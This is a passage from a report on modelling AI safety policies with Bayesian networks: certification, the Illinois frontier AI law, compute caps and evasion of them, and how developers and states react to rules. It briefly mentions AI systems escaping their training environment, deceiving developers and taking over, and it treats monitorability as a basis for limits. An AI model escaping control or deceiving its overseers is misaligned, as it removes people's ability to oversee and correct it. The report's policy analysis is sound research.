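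Adding these gives 0.0739 for P(Unsafe and Deployed) and an illustrative risk of 1.77%. The risk is higher because developers under pressure make 92% of the unsafe releases and comply less. Compliance is only about 62% when each developer is weighted by the unsafe systems it would have released.

Compliance might also depend on the flaw. A developer that suspects its system would fail has the most to gain from avoiding the test. If compliance is 50% for unsafe systems and about 76% for safe ones, the average is again 70%, but the illustrative risk is 2.05%. A regulator that publishes a single compliance figure therefore leaves out much of what an analyst needs. Knowing which developers did not comply and what they were building would help more.

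### Safe systems that the certifier blocks

A real certifier will also refuse some safe systems, which lowers the probabilities in the two rows for safe systems in the table for Deployed. If the certifier blocks 10% of the safe systems that developers want to release, those probabilities fall from 0.9 and 0.7 to 0.81 and 0.63.

The risk of harm doesn't change, because safe systems do no harm in the example network. An analyst who looks only at Harm would therefore see no downside to wrongful refusals and would always prefer a ban. One remedy is to report the number of safe releases next to the risk. The next table shows both for 1,000 systems, again with full compliance.

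| Per 1,000 systems (illustration) | No policy | Certification | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems released | 156 | 23 | 0 |
| Safe systems released | 630 | 567 | 0 |
| Cases of serious harm | 32 | 9 | 4 |

Moving from certification to a ban prevents about four more cases of serious harm but also blocks 567 safe releases. Whether the ban is worth it depends on how bad the harm is and how valuable the systems are. A ban looks absurd if serious harm means a costly data leak, but four cases in a thousand are intolerable if it means the deaths of millions of people. A modeller can add a variable for the benefits of release, with Unsafe and Deployed as parents, but someone still has to decide how to weigh those benefits against the harm.

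Even a fairly accurate certifier can provoke opposition by refusing safe systems. The one in the table stops about 133 unsafe systems and 63 safe ones, so nearly a third of its refusals are mistakes. Safe systems are so much more common than unsafe ones that even a 10% error rate blocks many of them. A stricter certifier that caught 95% of unsafe systems but blocked 40% of safe ones would prevent about three more cases of harm per thousand and block another 189 safe systems.

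### A published estimate for certification

Meyer's master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), applies a similar policy to Carlsmith's argument. The example is in the chapter *AMTAIR*, named after Meyer's software for turning written arguments into networks. Before the policy, a misaligned system has a 0.7 probability of being deployed. Meyer supposes that mandatory certification lowers this to between 0.1 and 0.2, and reports that existential risk falls from about 5% to about 1.2%. He describes this as a cut of "75%±15%".

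The size of the drop is plausible as arithmetic. If all the risk comes from deployed misaligned systems and is proportional to the probability of deploying them, then:

5% × 0.1 ÷ 0.7 = 0.7%

5% × 0.2 ÷ 0.7 = 1.4%

Meyer's 1.2% lies inside that range. But he also says, based on unnamed regulations in other fields, that certification might be 80–90% effective. Stopping 80–90% of deployments would lower the probability from 0.7 to between 0.07 and 0.14, and scaling would then give a risk of 0.5% to 1.0%. Meyer seems to have used the 10–20% that certification fails to stop as the new probability, instead of multiplying it by the old 0.7.

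The figures also do not come from a working model. Meyer introduces the types of intervention as things that "an ideal implementation would support", and the certification example as a policy that "might be evaluated". He shows no calculation for either the 1.2% or the 15-point margin.

Meyer also misattributes the starting value of 0.7 to Carlsmith's original model. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* doesn't contain that number. It gives no probability for deployment decisions, and none of its six premises has a probability of 70%. The figure does appear in the network that Meyer's software produced from Carlsmith's text, as the overall probability of deployment. In that network, the parents of the deployment variable are incentives to build advanced systems and deception by the AI. Misalignment isn't a parent, so the variable's table has no row for deployment given misalignment.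 An analyst who wanted to model certification would have to change all four of the table's rows, which have probabilities of 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.30.

The 5% baseline doesn't follow from the printed tables either. Meyer's excerpt from the network gives human disempowerment a probability of 0.208, and existential catastrophe a probability of 0.95 if disempowerment happens and zero if it doesn't. Multiplying 0.208 by 0.95 gives about 20%, four times the 5% that the excerpt lists for catastrophe. The 0.208 matches the product of Carlsmith's first three premises, but disempowerment is the fifth premise, and the product of the first five is 5.4%. Before testing a policy, an analyst should check that the network's tables produce its stated baseline.

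Even with corrected numbers, proportional scaling would be doubtful for Carlsmith's argument. His fourth premise concerns whether some deployed systems do enormous damage, and he notes that the danger grows with the number of developers able to build them. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each have a misaligned system and decide independently whether to deploy it. If each deploys with probability 0.7, at least one almost certainly will. If certification lowers that probability to 0.15, the chance of at least one deployment is still about 80%. Real decisions aren't independent, and ten deployments are presumably more dangerous than one, so the benefit would be larger than in this example. Still, cutting each developer's probability of deployment by 79% can reduce the chance of any deployment by much less.

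Carlsmith also describes "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence that nobody meant to give it. Certification before release wouldn't stop that. It is the same kind of risk as the laboratory route in the example network, and scaling everything by the deployment probability leaves this risk out.

### An enacted law: Illinois SB 315

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) became law in Illinois when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. It covers companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), a ban on false statements about risk and a duty to file company details start on January 1, 2027, and the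 other main duties start a year later.

The law firm Hunton, in *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), lists the duties in detail. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including how they review their assessments before deploying a model. They must also hire independent auditors every year. Hunton lists no requirement to obtain approval before release, so the certification column would misrepresent the Act. Its duties enter the example network in several places, and the assignments below are one interpretation.

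| Duty under the Act | Table that it changes |
|---|---|
| Assess catastrophic risks and apply mitigations | Unsafe, both rows |
| Review the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy | Deployed, mainly the two unsafe rows |
| Publish a transparency report at or before release | Deployed, the unsafe rows, if publicity makes developers more careful |
| Protect unreleased models from theft and manage the risks of internal use | Harm, the row for "unsafe, not deployed" |
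| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency | Harm, the row for "unsafe, deployed", if authorities can limit the damage |
| Annual independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, penalties for violations | Compliance |
| File company details every year | None directly |

Other developers may also learn from incident reports what to avoid. Modelling that effect requires a second time period in the network, for the same reason that modelling a rule on withdrawing systems does.

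One law therefore changes several tables at once. Eberhardt and Scheines define an intervention as acting on only one variable, and call interventions that act on several "fat-hand". An analyst can use a separate switch for each duty or a single switch with arrows into every affected table. Separate switches are better for working out which duty does the most good, but a single switch is simpler if the only question is whether to pass the Act.

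The audits set Illinois apart. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as adding independent verification to rules that had relied on developers' own documents. An auditor checks whether a developer is meeting its obligations, so an audit fits most naturally as a parent of Compliance. In that position it can improve safety only by improving compliance, so it adds little if following the frameworks does little for safety.

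Suppose that a developer that follows its framework releases 30% fewer unsafe systems and halves the risk from those it keeps in the laboratory. Full compliance would then lower the overall risk from 3.25% to 2.29%. If half of developers would comply without audits and 80% would comply with them, audits lower the risk from 2.77% to 2.49%, a reduction of 0.29 percentage points before rounding. Even audits that achieved full compliance would lower it by only 0.48 points. Stronger frameworks would increase both reductions.

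The rule on protecting unreleased models shows how much the effect of one duty can depend on the others. Suppose it halves the laboratory risk from 0.02 to 0.01. In the original example network, this lowers the overall risk from 3.25% to 3.18%, a cut of 2%. Someone who tested the duties one at a time would probably drop it. But if certification is already in force, the same change lowers the risk from 0.86% to 0.66%, a cut of 23%, because most of the unsafe systems are now in the laboratory. (Both comparisons are illustrations.)

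The most important number for this part of the Act is how much audits would improve compliance, and it's disputed. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WTOP News, 2026) reports an objection from the industry group TechNet that Illinois would in effect be asking private auditors to make highly subjective decisions. In the network, this objection concerns the link between the audit and Compliance. If auditors can't tell a developer that manages its risks from one that only keeps good paperwork, developers may improve their paperwork without making an unsafe release any less likely. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are also small amounts for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The audit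 requirement doesn't begin until 2028, so for now an analyst has to estimate its effect from expert judgement or from audits in other industries.

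## How is a limit on computing power written into the network?

The Illinois Act uses an amount of computing power, 10²⁶ operations, to determine which companies have duties. A government could also limit computing power itself, so that nobody trains an AI model above a certain size. Researchers call computing power "compute" and measure the compute used for training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

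The example network has no place for such a limit. Compute is a quantity, so a yes-or-no variable can't represent it. The limit also takes years to have its full effect, and it affects harm only through several intermediate steps. Less compute means less capable models, so dangerous capabilities arrive later, and the extra time may or may not help people make them safe.

### One copy of each variable per year

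The usual solution is a dynamic Bayesian network, which has one copy of each variable for every year. A simple version has three variables: Compute, the size of the year's largest training run; Efficiency, how much developers get out of each operation thanks to better algorithms; and Capability. Within each year, Compute and Efficiency are the parents of Capability. An arrow also runs from each variable to its copy for the next year.

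If the same tables apply every year, a network covering twenty years needs no more probabilities than one covering two. Feedback, such as AI systems helping with AI research, becomes an arrow from this year's Capability to next year's Efficiency.

Capability depends on effective compute, which is compute multiplied by efficiency. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy uses this measure to forecast AI progress. The modeller can calculate with the quantities directly or sort them into bands, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. With bands, a legal limit has to fall on the edge of a band, or one band will contain both legal and illegal training runs.

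To model a lasting cap, an analyst intervenes on Compute in every year from the cap's start. Changing Compute only in the first year models a one-year limit, after which growth resumes.

### Caps, export controls and thresholds

A cap cuts off the upper part of the distribution of training runs. An export control on chips shifts the distribution downwards for the countries it targets. A legal threshold that only triggers duties leaves the distribution roughly as it was and changes other tables. The numbers below are invented, and every country starts from the same distribution for simplicity.

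| Largest training run next year (illustration) | No policy | Cap at 10²⁷ | Export control, targeted country | Legal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²⁶ FLOP | 30% | 30% | 55% | 30% |
| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP | 50% | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 20% | 0% | 5% | 20% |

The cap column assumes that developers who would have gone over the limit train just below it, because a developer with the chips for a larger run will probably use as much compute as the law allows. Deleting the top band and rescaling the other two to 37.5% and 62.5% would instead condition on the largest run staying under 10²⁷, which puts too much weight on small runs.

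Proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an example with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. (An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.)

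The lower limit would reduce training compute below the level already reached, since developers used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Existing models would remain, so the arrow from one year's Capability to the next has to carry their capability forward. Otherwise, the network will show capability collapsing on the day the treaty starts.

To model an export control, the modeller needs a separate Compute variable for each country or company. The Korea Times opinion piece *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and China's at 15%. If the largest training runs were in the same proportion, China's would be a fifth the size of America's. Halving China's would put it further behind but wouldn't change when the first country reaches a dangerous capability, as long as that country is the United States. The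 modeller therefore has to decide whether harm depends on which country reaches that capability first or on how many countries reach it.

Current laws use compute thresholds to decide which models bring extra duties for their developers, but they don't cap compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ FLOP and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. In the network, such a law adds a variable for whether it covers a model. This variable depends on Compute and has arrows to the tables for Unsafe, Deployed, Harm and Compliance, much as with the Illinois duties. Developers might also keep some models just under the threshold, which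 would slightly change the compute distribution.

A fixed threshold also restricts capability less as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, developers can reach the capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP with 10²⁴ after 2.1 years. One response is to limit capability instead. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI suggested in November 2026 that the first industry-wide limit should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one common benchmark. Such a limit would be an intervention on Capability. Better algorithms wouldn't weaken it in the same way, but its effectiveness would depend on the quality of the tests.

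### How much delay does a freeze buy?

Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 100,000 times today's effective compute, that compute grows fivefold a year, and that efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year, and the illustrative arrival time is:

log(100,000) ÷ log(5 × 3) = 4.3 years

If a treaty freezes compute at today's level, only efficiency still grows:

log(100,000) ÷ log(3) = 10.5 years

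The freeze causes a delay of 6.2 years. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the date is 3.4 years away without the freeze and 6.4 years away with it, a delay about half as long.

| Yearly growth in efficiency (illustration) | Arrival if compute grows 5x a year | Arrival if compute is frozen | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5.0 years | 16.6 years | 11.6 years |
| 3x | 4.3 years | 10.5 years | 6.2 years |
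| 3.5x | 4.0 years | 9.2 years | 5.2 years |
| 6x | 3.4 years | 6.4 years | 3.0 years |

Without a policy, efficiency growth hardly affects the arrival date, which varies by less than two years across the table, but it greatly changes the effect of a freeze. Two forecasters could therefore agree closely about when AI will become dangerous and still disagree by a factor of four about how much a cap would achieve.

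Estimates of efficiency growth cover much of this range. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate about 3.5x a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that effective compute has recently grown about 10x a year, which would leave only 2x for efficiency if compute grew fivefold. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, projects in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that software efficiency will increase between a thousandfold and a hundred-millionfold by 2035. Over nine years, that is roughly 2x to 8x a year, although it includes gains from AI systems doing research. METR lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties in its forecasts.

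Compute is easier to count, but its future growth is uncertain too. Epoch AI's 2025 *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* said that training compute could grow fivefold a year for another one to two years, as developers gave training a larger share of their chips, and then slow at some point. The growth rate affects the benefit of a cap, which is measured against what would have happened without one. If compute only tripled each year, the capability would arrive in 5.2 years without a policy, and the freeze would add another 5.2 years instead of 6.2.

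In a network, the growth rate of efficiency can be a variable with a probability for each value. If 3x and 6x are equally likely, a freeze lowers the probability that the capability arrives within ten years from 100% to 50%. This change in probability describes the effect better than an average delay of 4.6 years, because neither growth rate would produce that delay.

### Does less compute also slow research?

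So far, efficiency in the network has grown independently of compute. But researchers need chips to run the experiments that test new algorithms. If that dependence matters, the network needs an arrow from each year's Compute to the next year's Efficiency.

Whitfill and colleagues build a model around this arrow. The yearly improvement in algorithms depends on how much compute goes into experiments and on how much harder new ideas have become to find. After an initial adjustment, this gives:

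growth of efficiency = (λ / β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how strongly research responds to compute, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rates are logarithmic, as in the delay calculation. Efficiency has no other source of growth, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of everything that depends on it. Whitfill and colleagues apply this to the "time horizon" of AI systems, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes in half of its attempts. A permanent freeze on compute would eventually bring progress almost to a stop.

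Their evidence is mostly about a different arrow, the one from compute to capability. In two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the algorithms stay the same while training compute varies, and the time horizon rises fairly steadily with compute. That supports the link from compute to capability, but it can't show that experiments drive algorithms. They assume that experiments do, and they call this assumption contestable. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but many other things may have too, including the number of AI researchers.

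An appendix to the paper adds researchers as a second input. If growth in their number slows in step with growth in compute, the result doesn't change. Such a slowdown is plausible when investment falls sharply but less so under a cap, because a treaty that freezes chips doesn't require labs to cut researchers. An analyst modelling a cap should therefore use the version with researchers and let their number keep growing.

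If half of the logarithmic growth in efficiency in the illustration comes from growing compute, a freeze cuts efficiency growth from 3x to about 1.7x a year (the square root of 3). The capability then arrives after 21.0 years instead of 10.5, and the delay rises from 6.2 years to 16.7. This overstates the effect somewhat, since the slowdown wouldn't be immediate.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett found evidence against a strong arrow from compute to algorithmic progress. He catalogued 36 innovations used in training LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute it took to develop each. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett also worked on the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would restrict research on algorithms as well as training.

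DeepSeek-V3 shows what developers can do with fewer chips. Its Chinese developer faced American export controls, and its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale. An idea can take little compute to discover and still need a lot to be useful. If so, multiplying compute by efficiency is too simple, because a cap would also reduce the value of the algorithms that researchers later find.

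The network should also reflect which compute the policy limits. A cap on single training runs doesn't restrict experiments and could even free chips for them. *Keep the Future Human* counts the compute used to make a finished model, including any larger model that produced its training data, but excludes discarded trial models. The added arrow should therefore start from a separate variable for experimental compute, which this kind of cap wouldn't reduce.

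### Evasion and the end of the cap

Some developers will try to train above the limit. If one of them secretly uses ten times the permitted compute, the illustrative arrival time falls from 10.5 years to 8.4. If the largest secret run instead doubles in size every year, the capability arrives after 6.4 years, and the cap delays it by only 2.2 years, compared with 6.2 if everyone complies. To include evasion in the network, the modeller adds a variable for the largest run anyone carries out, legal or not, with the legal limit and the chance of detection among its parents.

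Distributed training, in which many small groups of chips work on one model over a network, makes hidden runs harder to find. Scher and colleagues would ban more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would perform about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so four such groups could together reach the treaty's upper limit in that time if working over a network didn't slow them down. Real networks would slow them down, but this risk is why the treaty also relies on tracking chips and on whistleblowers.

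Detecting a violation late may be as bad as not detecting it at all. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers a violation during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and their progress speeds up further progress. A delay of several days in detecting the violation might then be too long. A network with yearly steps can't represent a delay of days, so the modeller would need much shorter steps for that stage.

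Even a cap that everyone obeys may end. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a developer that stops scaling up will later resume at its old rate or catch up to where it would have been. In the illustration, a three-year freeze delays the capability by 1.8 years if compute resumes its fivefold growth from the frozen level. If developers have stockpiled chips and return immediately to the old trend, there is no delay, and effective compute increases 125-fold when the freeze ends. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between these two cases but doesn't know where.

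### Published simulations of compute limits

GATE, a model of AI and the world economy from the research organisation Epoch AI, follows investment into chips and algorithms, then into automation and economic growth, and back into investment. The paper describing it, *GATE* (2025), lists caps on large training runs and taxes on hardware among the scenarios that users can try, but its discussion of these policies doesn't estimate how long a delay they would cause. GATE also assumes a single planner who invests for everyone's benefit. Such a planner has no reason to evade a cap, so the model would tend to overstate how well a cap works.

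Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much a slowdown in spending, rather than a cap, would delay AI milestones. They compare OpenAI's forecasts of its own spending up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, with a continuation of the past trend. With the slowdown, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80% reliability on those tasks is delayed by seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

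The estimate closest to an actual policy comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors check these disclosures, and that companies limit the share used for research and training that make models more capable. In their example of a company's current use, that share is 64%. They roughly estimate that capping it at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, which they call "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover.

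A cut of more than three quarters would delay the capability by only a year because a single cut lowers the level of compute without stopping its growth. In the simple illustration, dividing compute by about four and then letting it resume growing fivefold a year delays the capability by only half a year. Larsen and Dean include experiments in the share that they cap, which is one reason to expect a longer delay from their proposal. They published the proposal quickly and aren't very confident in its details.

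An earlier post, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, compares different kinds of limit. In one scenario, companies that have fully automated software engineering must use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Most of the time this limit adds comes while AI systems are still relatively weak. A rule that let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research would slow progress less at first and more later. AI Futures Project considers later the better time because the risks are higher and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof similarly argues against simple pauses because they don't add the most time where capabilities are most dangerous.

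These results depend heavily on whether software can improve by itself. Whitfill and colleagues rule out an explosion driven by software alone, the case in which a compute cap would be weakest. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) allows for one, and in most of its simulations software accounts for the majority of progress towards human-level AI. In some runs, AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence within months, and a cap could be nearly useless. In others, progress stalls until more compute is available, so a cap could be decisive.

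### From delay to risk

None of these simulations shows that a delay makes AI safer. To connect the delay to the example network, someone has to say how it changes the tables. One possible assumption is that 6.2 more years let developers under pressure find and fix more flaws, so that P(Unsafe) under pressure falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Then:

P(Unsafe and Deployed) = 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.012 = 0.108

P(Harm) = 0.108 × 0.2 + (0.16 − 0.108) × 0.02 = 0.0226

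The illustrative risk falls from 3.25% to 2.26%. If the benefit is proportional to the delay and efficiency grows sixfold a year, P(Unsafe) under pressure falls only to about 0.25, and the risk falls only to 2.76%. Disagreement about algorithmic progress therefore leads to different estimates of harm.

The drop from 0.3 to 0.2 is an assumption that the calculation does not support, though there is a reasonable case for something like it. Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligent AI before somebody builds it. If they are right, the only way to have a solution in time is to build it later. AI Futures Project expects a slower pace to increase the total effort spent on safety and to give society longer to react. In one example, it supposes that risk-based regulation lowers the probability of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%, but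 only to illustrate how a risk limit might work.

A cap could also increase risk. Some safety research needs a lot of compute, so a general cap would slow that research too. Algorithms that improve during a freeze can also make progress more abrupt once it ends. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats this unused software efficiency as the largest such overhang and the fastest to be used up. Less careful developers might also catch up with the leaders during the freeze, which would raise competitive pressure. If an abrupt restart raised P(Unsafe) under pressure to 0.35, the illustrative risk would rise to 3.74%, and the cap would have done harm.

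Delay seems more likely to help than to hurt if people use the time for safety work and the limit doesn't end all at once. Both conditions depend more on the design of the policy than on the number of years. A rule that reserves compute for safety research has its own arrow into the Unsafe node, so it could lower the risk even if it caused no delay.

The effect of a delay also depends on whether the question sets a deadline for the harm. The example network has no deadline, so a delay reduces the risk only if it changes what developers build or release. If the question were about harm within ten years, a freeze that moved the capability from 4.3 years to 10.5 would remove that risk entirely, even if the same harm followed a year later. Carlsmith's premises run to 2070, so a six-year delay that changed nothing else would lower his total only by the probability that the catastrophe would otherwise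 have come in the last six years before that date.

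## What happens when companies and states react to the policy?

Every calculation so far has changed only the tables that the policy acts on. Certification, for instance, lowered the release rates for unsafe systems, but competitive pressure stayed at 60% and the risk from an unsafe system in the laboratory stayed at 2%. These calculations assume independent mechanisms, which means that changing how one variable gets its value doesn't change how the others get theirs.

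The assumption is usually reasonable when a table describes how a machine fails. But much of the example network describes developers' decisions, which may change in response to the policy.

### Lucas's criticism of policy models

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), raised this objection against the economic models of his day. Modellers used past data to estimate how households and firms respond to things like income and prices, then put a new policy into the model and calculated the result. In outline:

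next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ, chance)

Here θ stands for the numbers that describe people's behaviour. The modellers assumed that θ would stay the same whatever the government did. Lucas replied that θ reflects decisions people made with certain policies in mind, so a new policy gives them a reason to decide differently. He therefore wrote θ as θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule. A change in the rule affects the economy directly and also changes θ.

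In a Bayesian network, λ corresponds to the policy switch and θ to the tables for people's decisions. The switch needs an arrow into every decision the policy gives someone a reason to change, including decisions the law doesn't mention.

One of Lucas's examples is inflation. Models fitted to past data implied that a government could get permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas described an economy in which sellers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of the rise for stronger demand for their own goods:

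output above normal = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose k is 0.5 and everybody expects 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then raises output 1% above normal, and inflation and output are reliably linked in data from such years. If the government aims for 4% every year, people come to expect 4% and the gain disappears. Lucas wrote that the models had roughly forecast the start of the inflation of his time, but not the unfavourable shift that followed in the relationship between inflation and output.

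Companies can react to regulation by changing their behaviour only when they are being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. A regulator who assumed that test results still predicted emissions on the road would have thought these cars much cleaner than they were.

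Lucas also warned that a model can make good short-term forecasts and still be unreliable for simulating policies. The forecasts may be good because the rules haven't changed much. The same caution would apply to a network that had correctly predicted several years of AI incidents if governments had passed no important laws in those years.

Economists could adapt their models to account for people's reactions to policy. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* simulated different rates of money growth in existing models of the American economy, letting people's expectations respond to each rate. An AI policy modeller can do something similar by keeping the tables that describe technology and recalculating those that describe choices.

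### Two reactions in the example network

Suppose certification is in force and developers start using their uncertified systems inside the company, where no certificate is needed, for example to write code or run experiments. An unsafe system that stays in the laboratory now has more access and more tasks, so its probability of causing serious harm rises from 0.02 to 0.06.

Certification still cuts the probability of an unsafe release to 0.0234, which leaves 0.1966 for unsafe systems that developers don't release:

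P(Harm) = 0.0234 × 0.2 + 0.1966 × 0.06 = 0.00468 + 0.01180 = 0.0165

The illustrative risk is 1.65%, not the 0.86% that the network gave without the reaction. Certification still halves the original 3.25%, but most of the remaining risk now comes from systems that nobody released. (This calculation applies the higher figure to every unsafe system in the laboratory. If developers used only the refused systems in this way, and not those they would have held back anyway, the risk would be 1.39%.)

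The compute cap can provoke a different reaction. In the earlier illustration, it lowered P(Unsafe) under pressure to 0.2 and the overall risk to 2.26%, with P(Pressure) still at 0.6. But if rivals catch up with the leaders under the cap, a government that had written off the race may decide that it can win. Suppose that P(Pressure) rises to 0.8 as a result:

P(Unsafe) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18

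P(Unsafe and Deployed) = 0.16 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.134

P(Harm) = 0.134 × 0.2 + 0.046 × 0.02 = 0.0277

The illustrative risk is 2.77%, so the rivalry wipes out about half of the cap's benefit.

Reactions can also make a policy more effective. Developers under pressure who know that flawed systems won't get a certificate have a reason to build fewer of them. If this lowers their probability of building an unsafe system from 0.3 to 0.2, and the laboratory risk stays at 0.02, certification brings the illustrative risk down to 0.61%. An analyst who includes only evasion will be too pessimistic about some policies.

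### Working out what a developer would choose

All of these reactions were simply assumed. An influence diagram lets the modeller derive a reaction from what the developer wants. It is a Bayesian network with two extra kinds of node:

- A decision node represents a choice. Arrows into it come from whatever the decision-maker knows when choosing.
- A utility node represents how much the decision-maker gains or loses, depending on its parents.

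The decision node starts without a probability table. To build one, the modeller calculates the expected utility of every option in each situation the decision-maker might face, and enters the best option for that situation. The result is an ordinary Bayesian network, so the modeller can calculate the risk of harm as before.

Consider a developer that has to decide, with certification in force, whether to use its unsafe, uncertified systems internally or lock them away. Suppose that using one is worth $50 million to the company, and that an accident would cost the company $500 million. The law also forbids such use, inspectors catch it 25% of the time, and the penalty is F million dollars. All these numbers are invented for illustration. In millions of dollars, the expected utilities are:

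- Use internally: 50 − 0.06 × 500 − 0.25 × F = 20 − 0.25 × F
- Lock away: −0.02 × 500 = −10

The two are equal when the penalty F is $120 million. Below that, the developer uses the systems and the illustrative risk is 1.65%. Above it, the developer locks them away and the risk is 0.86%. Raising the penalty from $1 million to $100 million therefore has no effect on this developer, and the Illinois Act's maximum of $3 million for repeat violations would be far too small to change its decision. Better inspection that caught half of the violations would lower the necessary penalty to $60 million.

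Real developers differ, so the change would be more gradual. If the value of internal use were spread evenly between $30 million and $70 million, the first developers would stop at a penalty of $40 million and the last at $200 million. At $120 million, half would have stopped, and the risk would be 1.25%.

The developer also acts on its own beliefs about the danger, which may not match the modeller's. If it thinks that internal use adds one percentage point to the probability of an accident, rather than four, the necessary penalty rises to $180 million. This matters for AI because companies and their critics disagree about the risks. A modeller who gives the developer the same probabilities as the rest of the network leaves out that disagreement.

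### Several decision-makers

An influence diagram with one decision-maker can't show why a cap would increase rivalry, because each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. A multi-agent influence diagram gives every company or government its own decision and utility nodes. If the arrows also stand for causes, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* calls the diagram a causal game.

Solving the game means finding a decision rule for each participant, that is, a rule specifying what it does in each situation it might face. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant could do better by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs.

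*Reasoning about Causality in Games* applies this to a proposal by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to ban home insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones. Insurers had been attracting customers with low prices and then charging them more when they renewed. The regulator expected the ban to lower prices for renewing customers and make customers better off on average.

The model has two insurers and uses data from the British market. A policy costs £206 to supply, and a customer values it at £296. Switching insurer costs a customer £38 in time and trouble, but 28% of customers never switch. Before the ban, both firms charge new customers £206 and renewing customers £244, the most they can charge without driving away those willing to switch.

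After the ban, a firm that wants to win a new customer has to offer the same low price to all its existing ones. Charging existing customers high prices is more profitable, so one firm charges everybody £288 and the other £250. The ban reduces a customer's average gain from having insurance from £52 to about £23. If the regulator also removes the cost of switching, both firms charge £224 and the average gain rises to £72.

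This prediction comes from a model that its creators call highly simplified, and it is not evidence of what British insurers did. The model assumes two firms that always find their most profitable price, which describes a real market poorly. But the mechanism is plausible, and an analyst who kept the firms' pricing rules fixed could not have found it. The example is also encouraging for regulators, because they can use the same model to find both the problem and an addition that fixes it.

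### Whether people know about the policy in advance

Companies and states can react only to a policy they know about. To represent this, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* gives each variable in the game a new parent that describes how the variable's value is determined. The new parent is the decision rule if the variable is a decision, and the probability table otherwise.

The modeller then draws arrows into each decision rule from the tables and other decision rules that matter to that choice. In the certification example, the developer's rule for internal use would have arrows from the table for inspections and from the utility table that contains the penalty. These arrows show where the assumption of independent mechanisms fails. They can form loops, because two rivals may each choose a rule in response to the other's. The arrows between the original variables still form no loops.

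There are now two places to intervene:

- If participants know about the policy before choosing their decision rules, the modeller changes one of the new variables. The effects can spread along the arrows to other people's rules.
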